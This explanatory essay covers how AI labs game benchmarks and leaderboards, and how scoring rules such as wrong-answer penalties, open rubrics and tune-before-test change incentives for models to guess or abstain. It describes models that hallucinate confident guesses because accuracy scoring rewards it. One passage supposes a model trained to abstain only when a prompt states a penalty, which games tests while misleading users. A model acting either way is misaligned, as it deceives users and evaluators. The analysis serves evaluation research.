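In the contest without luck, no lab games the benchmark if passing the next model always costs more than the higher place is worth. So an operator that can't shrink the difference in reward between places can try to make passing the next model more expensive.

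### Training every model before the test

One family of language models can seem better than another simply because its developer trained it more on the kind of task being tested. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) suggested correcting for this by fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them. Later papers call this tune-before-test or train-before-test.

Chen and colleagues add common training to their contest as a first move. The operator announces how much every model will get, and the labs then decide how much preparation of their own to add. The operator then tunes a copy of each model and ranks the copies by score. Training for a benchmark has diminishing returns, so the common training uses up the easy gains, and a lab needs much more preparation to gain another point.

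The three labs from earlier have models that score 80, 78 and 75 without gaming. When first place was worth $8 million, B could gain $3.8 million by spending about $1 million to pass A. If the common training leaves the score gaps between the models unchanged but makes every extra point four times as expensive, B would have to spend $4 million for the same gain, so it would do better not to try. C would have to spend $9 million to gain $1.2 million. No lab would game the benchmark, and the ranking would be correct. If first place were worth $16 million, the operator would have to make points about 12 times as expensive to prevent gaming.

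The operator doesn't know the reward gap, but it can err on the side of too much common training. Chen and colleagues prove that once labs have no reason to game, adding more of it cannot give them one.

The result is weaker when luck affects scores, because raising the cost of gaming then reduces it but doesn't stop it. In the earlier version with random errors, labs A and B each added 0.8 points by gaming when first place was worth $8 million. If those points cost four times as much, each lab adds 0.2 points.

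### From 18 steps to 384,668

Chen and colleagues estimated how much extra training it would take to change the ranking of the Qwen2.5 models on Winogrande, the pronoun test. Without common training, 18 extra steps are enough to change the order of two models. After 500 steps of common training, the 7-billion-parameter model would need 5,890 extra steps to match the 14-billion-parameter one. After 3,000 steps of common training, getting any two models to swap places would take at least 384,668 extra steps, or about 3.1 million training examples.

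The figure is extrapolated from curves fitted to the models' scores, since nobody ran that training, and much of its size comes from the shape of those curves. On the scale used for the fit, a score rises with the logarithm of one plus the number of steps, so the first 18 steps raise it as much as the roughly 54,000 steps that follow step 3,000. The published estimate is higher still because a better model also tends to gain more from the common training, which widens its lead. A different curve that fitted the observed scores equally well could give a very different number, though probably still a large one.

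A far smaller amount of common training might be enough. In one of the paper's examples, a higher place is worth the cost of 1,000 training steps, and about four steps of common training deter the lower-ranked lab from trying to overtake the one above it. This assumes that the better model learns three times as fast as the weaker one. If both learned at the same rate, the same formula would give about 73 steps, which is still very little.

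The test was favorable because Qwen2.5 models of different sizes clearly differ in ability. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a smaller model could not catch up with a larger one no matter how long it trained. Chen and colleagues expect rival labs' models to be closer in ability. Their assumptions held on most of the nine benchmarks they tried, "despite a few anomalies."

### Are the new rankings better?

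Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks with and without common training. Common training raised the chance that two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order from about 76% to about 88%. The paper reports this as a rise in Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, from 0.52 to 0.76. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

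Benchmarks can agree with each other and still be wrong. The new rankings might all reflect how well a model responds to fine-tuning, which matters little to someone who will use the model without fine-tuning it. But among models not yet trained to follow instructions, those that were better at predicting ordinary text before the common training also tended to rank higher after it, which is evidence against this explanation. The study used existing models, whose developers weren't expecting the common training, so it can't show whether labs would stop gaming benchmarks if they expected it.

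In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model beat the original by an average of 27 points. After every model received similar preparation, the gap almost vanished, although a version trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept its advantage.

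Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported progress came from familiarity with the task. That is plausible, but the preparation may also have taught the original model some of the reasoning that the other versions had already learned. For a customer who downloads a fine-tuned version for math, the 27 points could still be a real improvement.

### What the operator cannot train

To tune a model, the operator needs access to its weights or a lab willing to do the training. Zhang and colleagues used only open models with up to 14 billion parameters, but most of the top models on Arena are closed. If a lab tuned its own entry, it would be carrying out a step meant to prevent it from gaming the leaderboard.

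Tuning the models is also expensive. The experiment with 61 models and 24 benchmarks produced 1,464 tuned models, each the best of three training runs. The operator of a leaderboard for much larger models would have to pay for this tuning again with every release.

The choice of training data can also change the result. Wang and Heckel tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems, and its accuracy on the math test MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Some benchmarks have no suitable training data. The training questions supplied with MMLU mostly test reading comprehension, while the benchmark tests general knowledge.

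Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question. It then answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times, and the training rewards the answer it gives most often. Changing the solved question changed the MATH500 results by less than a point.

Neither method transfers easily to agents. Zhang and colleagues required at least 1,000 training examples per benchmark, and most of their benchmarks are multiple choice. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, and an agent must work through each one in a software environment, which makes training slow and expensive. Rewarding the most common answer works for math because correct answers match, but it is harder to apply to code because two correct repairs to the same program may share hardly any lines.

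Common training also doesn't remove some differences between models. A model that has memorized the test answers will still be able to reproduce them afterward. A lab could try to build models that respond unusually well to the operator's training, which would be a new way to game the ranking. And the operator ranks a tuned copy that no customer will use, so Zhang and colleagues still recommend ordinary testing for judging a model as sold.

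### Keeping the questions secret

Keeping test questions hidden prevents models from memorizing the answers. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

One recommendation is to keep the questions private but publish what the test measures and the evidence that it does so, much as the College Board does with the SAT. Secrecy is harder to maintain when testing AI than when testing students. A student forgets most of an exam, but to test a closed model the operator has to send every question to the lab's servers, where the lab can record it. A hidden test therefore needs a steady supply of new questions.

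Outsiders also can't check a secret test, so they have to trust its operator. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face-recognition software on secret images, is easier to trust than Scale AI because it has no commercial stake in the results. Scale AI runs private leaderboards and also supplies training data to AI developers.

Secrecy also doesn't prevent a lab from training on the test task, since the lab can do that without seeing the questions. To discourage it, the operator has to keep the lab uncertain about the kind of task as well.

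### Drawing tasks at random

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyzes how keeping the tasks private changes what a lab prepares for. If the tasks are fixed and public, a lab gains nothing from working on anything else. But if the operator draws one task at random from a private pool, the lab does best to prepare for every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. If it overestimates what the operator can test, it will also prepare for tasks that the operator has no way of testing.

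A single task gives a very noisy score. The operator can average over more tasks, but each task it reveals helps the lab work out what is in the pool. If the operator draws k new tasks every round, the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. After t rounds the lab has seen kt tasks, and the paper's upper bound on the resulting harm grows in proportion to kt/(kt + F), where F is the number of tasks that matter to society. This is how the random error and the bound on harm change if F is 400 and the operator publishes a ranking every week.

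| Tasks drawn each week | Random error, compared with one task | Bound on harm after 25 weeks, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 32 | 18% | 67% |

The operator can escape this trade-off by changing the pool. If users report failures that the test missed and the operator adds tasks to cover them, what the lab has learned goes out of date. In simulations based on 48 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the harm kept growing when the pool stayed the same, but rose and then declined when the operator corrected it. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and update rarely, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default. But updating takes effort. HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

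The theory assumes a single lab that tries to maximize its expected score. A lab that needs to come first may prefer to gamble. Suppose there are ten kinds of task, the operator draws one, and nine labs score 70 on every kind. A tenth lab that also scores 70 on every kind has a 10% chance of first place. If it instead scores 90 on two kinds and 50 on the other eight, its average drops to 58, but its chance of first place doubles to 20%. In a winner-take-all contest, drawing a single task can therefore reward the specialization it is meant to prevent. Averaging over many tasks would remove the specialist's advantage but reveal more of the pool.

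### Limits on entries

Singh and colleagues proposed a cap of about three private variants, which would reduce what a lab gains from luck on Arena but not remove it. If the variants are equally good and each gets 1,000 votes, picking the best of three still adds about 9 points on average, compared with 21 for the best of 27. A cap also restricts labs that have many different models to test, and a lab can get around it by paying its own panel of judges to compare variants before it enters any.

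Discarding the votes from private testing would counter luck more effectively. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* points out that a lab cannot benefit from random error in the private test if the public score uses only votes cast after release. Arena marks a score based on private testing as preliminary, but it would have to withhold the score to keep it out of the launch announcement. Using only new votes also would not remove the lab's gain from choosing the variant that best suits visitors' tastes.

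A lab can also put several near-identical models on the public list. If ten equally good labs enter one model each, every lab has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. In simulations based on Arena's ratings from January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from one extra copy.

The same paper proposes a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each lab must rank its own models in advance. If a model scores higher than one its lab ranked above it, the operator cuts the lower-ranked model's score to match. Suppose a lab enters two identical copies of a model and ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 1,500 and the second happens to score 1,510, both count as 1,500. The lab's best score is always the score of the copy it ranked first, so the second copy gives it no extra chance to get lucky. The rule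 works even if the operator doesn't know which models are copies.

The method has a weak point when labs compete on several lists. A lab with a closed model and a slightly weaker open one may care more about winning among open models. It then has reason to rank the open model first, so that a poor result for the closed model can't lower the open model's score. The paper suggests correcting scores separately within each list, or ignoring a lab's own ranking once there are enough votes to separate its models.

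Even if each lab could enter only one model, the rankings would still depend on which models entered. *Leaderboard Hacking* found that adding or removing a single model moved 42% of the others up by at least one place. Some of that movement is noise, but for 38% of the models the effect was larger than removing the same number of votes at random could produce.

### Publishing every variant

Under Arena's April 2026 rules, a lab could not stop a public model's test once it had begun, and Arena would publish the result regardless. If Arena also published the scores from private tests, readers could see how many attempts a lab had made before it achieved a high rank.

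Disclosure is easy for the operator, though labs would have to reveal work they chose not to release, and some might test elsewhere instead. But disclosure doesn't change anyone's rank. A careful reader who learned that a model was the best of 27 versions could subtract 10 or 20 points from its score, but the many people who see only a list of names and ranks could not. Disclosure would reduce the reward for gaming only if the operator subtracted the points itself before ranking the models.

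### Declaring a tie

Many gaps between leading models are smaller than the random error in their scores, so an operator could rank such models as tied. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* notes that Arena published error margins in early 2026 but did not allow ties in its rankings.

Ties change what a lab can gain from a small improvement. Suppose A, B and C again have scores of 80, 78 and 75, and any model within 4 points of the leader shares first place. B already shares it and has no reason to pass A by a fraction of a point. But C can join the tie by adding 1 point, for $0.25 million, and A can push B out of it by adding slightly more than 2, for about $1 million. The incentive to game the benchmark has moved from the top score to the 4-point cutoff. Chen and colleagues describe the same effect when the top few places all earn an equal reward.

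Ties still help if sharing first place is worth much less than holding it alone, since thirteen labs could hardly all announce that they had the best programming model. But this depends on readers accepting the tie. If the table still lists models by exact score, journalists and labs can keep naming the one at the top.

### What would change a lab's plans

The earlier lab with a shared budget did 1 unit of reliability work and 7 units of gaming when each benchmark point was worth 8. If the operator halved the points that a unit of gaming adds but left the credit for reliability work unchanged, the lab would do 3 units of reliability work and 1 of gaming. If the change also halved the credit for reliability work, the lab would do 2 units of each, still twice as much reliability work as at the start. An operator can therefore make models more reliable without testing reliability, provided it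 reduces the points that gaming adds.

Tune-before-test removes the reward for gaming most directly, for open models and for tests with good training data. You-Rank-We-Rank and fresh votes remove the reward for gains that come from luck. Random tasks also work if the operator keeps changing the pool and averages over enough tasks that a lab can't rely on a lucky draw. Disclosure reduces the reward only if readers or the operator act on it. A cap on variants can make gaming harder to see, by moving the selection from Arena's servers to the lab's own. A secret test that the operator seldom refreshes can also hide gaming, because labs can gradually learn its questions while outsiders have no way to check.

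Without the labs' help, the operator can't use tune-before-test on the closed models that compete for first place. But it has complete control over the rule for scoring answers, so it can still change that.

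## Why does right-or-wrong scoring reward guessing?

An accuracy score gives zero points for both wrong answers and abstentions, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right, p, is above zero. A model that picks one of 200 equally plausible years for the bakery in Builth Wells earns 0.005 points on average, compared with zero for abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers. The proof assumes a finite list of possible answers, at least one of which is correct. Their probabilities of being correct therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a nonzero chance of being correct.

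Over a long test, the small gains from guessing add up. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday, which a guess gets right one time in 365. On 10,000 such questions, a model that always named a date would get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, yet it would score higher on accuracy than a model that always abstained and so made no errors. Language models face many questions like this because a fact that appears only once in their training text, such as an obscure person's birthday, follows no pattern they could use to work it out.

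### The confidence threshold

The penalty score gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. Answering then earns, on average,

p − L(1 − p).

This is above zero when p(1 + L) is larger than L, so a model should answer only if

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. With a penalty of 9, one wrong answer cancels nine correct ones, so answering raises the expected score only if the model would be right more than nine times out of ten. The last three columns give the average score for answering at different chances of being right.

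| Penalty L | Confidence threshold | 60% chance | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

An operator that dislikes negative scores can give partial credit for abstaining instead. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. A model with probability p of being correct averages p by answering and t by abstaining, so answering raises its expected score only when p exceeds t. This rule is equivalent to deducting L for a wrong answer if t equals L/(1 + L), because subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t then turns 1, t and 0 into 1, 0 and −L.

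Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 30. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it scores (50 − 60)/100, or −0.10. With 75% credit for abstaining and no penalty, it scores (50 + 22.5)/100, or 0.725, which converts to the first score as (0.725 − 0.75)/0.25 = −0.10. The same conversion applies to every model's average, so both scoring rules rank models in the same order.

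Exams for people have penalized wrong answers for decades. The first version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, lists India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. (That version gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3.) A small penalty discourages only guesses that are close to random. On a test with five options per question, a quarter-point penalty sets the threshold at 20%, so a student who can rule out even one option should guess.

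The threshold describes the best policy for a lab that wants the highest average score, which is not quite the same as wanting first place.

### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues checked how four well-known leaderboards grade abstentions: Stanford's HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The first two combine existing benchmarks and the other two each have their own, for ten in total. Nine of the ten grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. On SWE-bench, for example, a model that responds that it can't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken fix.

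The exception is WildBench, where an AI grader rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The grader's instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't meaningfully help, and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations (plausible falsehoods presented as fact). An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

HLE also publishes a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. This measure doesn't penalize wrong answers in themselves, because a model that answered every question wrongly but stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

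Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers chose leaderboards they considered influential in mid-2025. HELM also includes tests outside its main ranking that reward models for abstaining. One of them describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But Google and OpenAI have reported results on several of the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks when presenting new models, so labs care about these scores.

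Even a test designed to recognize abstentions can end up being used to compare models only on accuracy. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and want models to skip questions when they aren't confident. But labs and journalists often quote only the share of correct answers.

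### Two OpenAI models on one test

Which of two OpenAI models looks better depends on that choice of number. Kalai and colleagues ran the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini on all of SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini leads GPT-5-mini by 4.6 points on accuracy, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. A very small penalty for each wrong answer (L) would reverse the order. The two models are about level at L = 0.08, and at L = 1 GPT-5-mini scores −0.05 and o4-mini −0.56. OpenAI's earlier figures for the same pair were 22% correct and 26% wrong for GPT-5-mini, against 24% and 75% for o4-mini. Three of the paper's four authors are current or former OpenAI employees, and the comparison makes the newer product look better. But the gap in errors is too large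 to depend on how they ran the test.

The researchers then repeated the test and told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now abstained on just 1.5% of questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. The instruction to guess added about 6 correct answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions. In the first test, GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions where a guess would have been right only about one time in ten.

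### Telling the model the rule

Kalai and colleagues call a rubric open if the model is given the scoring rule along with the question. With a closed rubric, the model sees only the question and has to assume either some penalty for wrong answers or none. Under an open rubric, the model might be told that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, so it should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. The operator can add such a rule to an existing benchmark without writing new questions.

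An open rubric can also set the penalty at zero. The research group Epoch AI has done this since August 27, 2026 on its *SimpleQA Verified* leaderboard, which uses 1,000 questions from a cleaned-up version of the test. The prompt describes the test as a "guessing game" with no penalty for wrong answers. Before the change, when models were given only the question, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% of the time. After the change, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

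This makes the leaderboard a fairer test of what models know, because a cautious model no longer loses points for declining to answer. It also removes the information about when models decline. Epoch AI considers declining better than answering wrongly, but its score treats the two the same.

### The consistency check

Kalai and colleagues next asked whether the scoring rule affects a lab's incentive to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The method they used was a consistency check, in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree; otherwise, the model abstains.

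In February 2026, they tested four models with and without the check on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They first used the bare questions, then added a rule that offered credit for abstaining, with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90% (penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9). The table below shows the average scores for the two lowest penalties. Each cell lists the score without the check, then the score with it.

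| Model | Rule unstated, L = 0 | Rule unstated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

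The check lowers all four models' scores in the first column, which shows ordinary accuracy, but it also makes the models much more reliable. At L = 1 the score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rate. The check cuts GPT-5's error rate from about 44% to 14% and Grok 4's from about 47% to 15%. For every 100 questions, GPT-5 gives 30 fewer wrong answers but also 7 fewer correct ones, so a lab competing on accuracy would reject the check.

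When models know the rule, the check raises every model's score at every penalty, including 3 and 9. All 16 differences in the table are statistically significant. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage labs to adopt the check, while scoring by accuracy with a closed rubric discourages them from doing so.

The second column complicates this conclusion. At L = 1, the check also helps when the model has not been told the rule, so the penalty alone is enough to reward the check. By the same arithmetic, a penalty of just over half a point would have been enough for all four models.

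The open rubric's distinctive contribution is at L = 0, where the check no longer lowers accuracy. Because the model is told never to abstain there, the researchers replaced the agreement test with a prompt to pick the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points come from having a second try. The result still matters to a lab because it shows that one system can do well under both rules, guessing when errors carry no penalty and holding back when the penalty is high.

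The extra answers and the judging step also cost money, which the experiment didn't adjust for. The experiment shows which choice would raise a score, but it includes no data on how labs choose what to build.

### Do models act on a stated penalty?

An open rubric is useful only if models respond to it, and in the experiment they did to a degree. Without the check, stating the rule at L = 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, and in all but one case the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But they still abstained far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better to answer "I don't know" to every question.

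Two other studies found that penalties had almost no effect. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models about penalties of up to 100 points on math, medical and science questions. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 for ten models and also asked them how confident they were. Neither their abstentions nor their stated confidence changed much. Instructing the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

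The models' stated confidence was still somewhat useful. When Wang and colleagues overrode the models' decisions and withheld every answer with a stated confidence below L/(1 + L), all ten models scored higher on HLE at high penalties. Their scores remained negative because the models were also overconfident.

The studies used different models, questions and wording, which may explain why one found a moderate response to penalties and the others found hardly any. GPT-5-mini abstained on most of SimpleQA without being prompted to, but was one of the ten models that barely reacted to penalties on harder problems. Models may be better at detecting that they lack a fact, such as a vice president's dates, than at detecting an error in a long calculation. All three studies found that today's models guess too much when errors are heavily penalized. This is a reason for operators to use open rubrics,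 since labs can work to improve on a test that every model fails.

### Three objections

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics, which leave this threshold unstated, are closer to ordinary use in this respect. But they reply that without a stated threshold, no single model can be best for everyone, because some people want a guess and others don't. Labs would also struggle to agree on a hidden threshold, much as students would complain about an exam with an unspecified penalty for wrong answers.

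That reply makes the test fair to labs, but it doesn't protect the town historian. A lab could train its model to abstain only when a prompt mentions a penalty. The model would then do well on every test that states its penalty, but still invent dates for people whose questions don't mention one. To catch this, an operator would also have to ask some questions without stating the penalty and penalize errors anyway.

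The second objection is that the right penalty depends on the situation. A made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator, and no one can say which kind of user a benchmark represents. The penalty also affects the ranking. When the rule is unstated and there is no check, Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last of the four models at L = 0 and second at L = 1. Kalai and colleagues answer that a stated threshold gives every lab the same target, even if the operator picks it arbitrarily or at random. Testing at several thresholds shows whether a model can adapt to different stakes. This seems a good answer as long as the operator publishes the scores for each penalty, since averaging them would again hide a judgment about which errors matter most.

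Finally, real answers don't fit neatly into correct, wrong and abstained. "Probably the 1840s" is more useful than "I don't know" and less risky than "1841". A biography with one wrong date is better than one that is wrong throughout, and sometimes the question itself is ambiguous. Kalai and colleagues agree that the three categories are incomplete, and would like benchmarks to handle hedged answers. They argue that three categories are still better than two, because right-or-wrong grading leaves no room for uncertainty. Until graders can handle hedges, though, a benchmark's operator has to decide whether "probably 1841" counts as an answer, and labs will have a reason to adjust their models' phrasing to that decision.

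### Scoring or training?

A new scoring rule does not change a finished model. A lab has to train a model to abstain, so better training methods might matter more than better leaderboards.

Methods already exist for training models with a penalty for wrong answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning often rewards only correct final answers, as an accuracy score does. Mohamadi and colleagues replaced that reward with a score that also penalizes wrong answers, and trained several copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on hard math problems, each with a different penalty. The last three columns show how three of the copies would score on leaderboards with different rules.

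| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.89 | 0.77 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Each copy ranks first under one of the three rules. A lab can produce any of the copies with this training method, and the leaderboard's rule determines which one ranks highest. Training with a penalty of 1 lowers accuracy by one point and almost halves the errors, a trade most users would surely accept. But a lab in a close race for accuracy might refuse to give up that point.

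Jha, Mahajan and colleagues got a similar result in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) by rewarding models during training for abstaining. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Training a single model to follow whatever penalty the prompt states has proved harder. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried it, the share of abstentions varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies. An open rubric with several penalties requires this ability. For now, labs can more easily train models for a leaderboard with one fixed penalty, at least with small models.

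The claim that accuracy scoring makes hallucinations persist also has to account for the cautious models that labs have already released. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored below its predecessor on SimpleQA accuracy, and Anthropic released a model that declined 82% of the questions on Epoch AI's version of the test. Both companies evidently saw some value in abstention that the accuracy score did not reward, perhaps because their customers complain about made-up answers. Making a model more reliable can lower a lab's score, but nobody has yet measured how much of the remaining hallucination is due to that penalty.

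## Does a penalty for wrong answers still work when only rank pays?

The confidence threshold is the right cutoff for a lab that wants the highest average score, but a lab that wants first place may do better with a different one. Forecasting contests have the same problem, because organizers often score forecasters with a rule that rewards honesty but give the prize only to the top scorer.

### Paying a weather forecaster

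Suppose a weather office pays a forecaster by how well her stated chance of rain matches what happens. A common rule is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score:

score = 1 − (y − x)²,

where y is the probability she reports, and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. She believes the chance of rain is 70%.

| Reported chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
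|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Her honest report has the highest expected score, so this is a proper scoring rule. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the office subtracted the distance between y and x instead of its square, her best report would be 100%.

The penalty score is a cruder version of the same idea. Whether a model answers or abstains in effect indicates only whether its chance of being right is above the threshold.

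LaRock (2026), in *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*, describes relying on this property in Kaggle's annual contest to predict college basketball games. He was tempted to lower his model's 93% chances for strong favorites because upsets happen, but worked out that any such change would make the expected Brier score worse. He left the forecasts alone and finished 21st of 3,485 entries. His reasoning holds only if the model's 93% is right, since correcting a biased model would improve the expected score. It also applies only to the expected score, while the contest ranks entrants by their actual scores.

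The choice of proper scoring rule matters in training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models with five such rules. They found that the models differed in calibration and in the kinds of errors they made, but less in overall accuracy.

### When only the winner gets paid

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters and one event. One believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so by her own estimate exaggerating raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80%.

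Honesty can even make winning impossible. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses, even though she is by far the best forecaster.

In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) show that forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0% or 100%. This makes a forecaster with sound judgment look overconfident, but someone who knows how much the forecasters exaggerate can correct for it and still get well-calibrated probabilities.

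Users of a language model can't easily make that correction. A weather office can turn an exaggerated 95% back into 80%, but a town historian has nothing to adjust when a model answers "1841" without giving a probability.

### Do real contestants do this?

Andrew Landgraf, a statistician, won Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest against more than 440 competitors. He modeled both the games and his competitors' submissions, then simulated 10,000 leaderboards to find the pair of entries that gave him the best chance of finishing in the top five, which earned a prize. In an interview reposted in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he estimated that his honest forecast had a 15% chance of a prize and the optimized pair 25%. Some of that gain probably came from having two entries.

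*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who was just as open about trying to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". The winner also considered how many competitors were making similar predictions, since a correct prediction that everyone shares doesn't move anyone ahead.

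Winners' accounts leave out the people who gambled and lost. Arfa (2015), who came 79th of 341 teams in that year's basketball contest, advised entrants in a talk to "gamble more" by adjusting their predictions for a few games by hand. Arfa also noted that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done this, which is the pattern gambling should produce. *Using Experts' Opinions in Machine Learning Tasks* (2020) found that the 2019 winner's published model would have placed 349th of 934 in the 2018 contest and 88th of 441 in 2017. The difference in rank could reflect ordinary luck as well as deliberate risk.

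These cases show that some skilled contestants exaggerate on purpose, but not how common this is. LaRock's result shows that an honest entry can still finish near the top of a large field.

### A lab three points behind

The same reasoning applies to abstention. In an invented example, a leaderboard deducts one point for each wrong answer, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. A lab is 3 points behind a rival whose score won't change, and its model has many questions left on which it is 40% likely to be right.

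Each guess would lose 0.2 points on average, so abstaining gives the best expected score, but it also guarantees that the lab finishes second. If the model guesses on 14 of the questions, it needs at least 9 right to take the lead, which happens about 5.8% of the time. Guessing lowers its expected score by 2.8 points, but a lab that cares only about first place should still guess, because abstaining gives it no chance of winning. Its users then get, on average, 8.4 more wrong answers and 5.6 more right ones than if the model had abstained.

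Rewarding rank can make a follower's model too bold, but it can also make a leader's model too cautious. Suppose a lab is 3 points ahead of a fixed rival and has 14 questions left, each of which its model is 60% likely to get right. Answering them all would add 2.8 points on average, but with a 5.8% chance of losing the lead. If the model abstains on all of them, the lab is certain to win.

### When the distortion matters

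The following table shows the number of 40% guesses that gives the trailing lab its best chance at different distances from the rival.

| Points behind | Guesses | Chance of taking the lead | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 18% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.8% | −2.8 |
| 7 | 34 | 0.8% | −6.8 |
| 15 | 74 | 0.02% | −14.8 |

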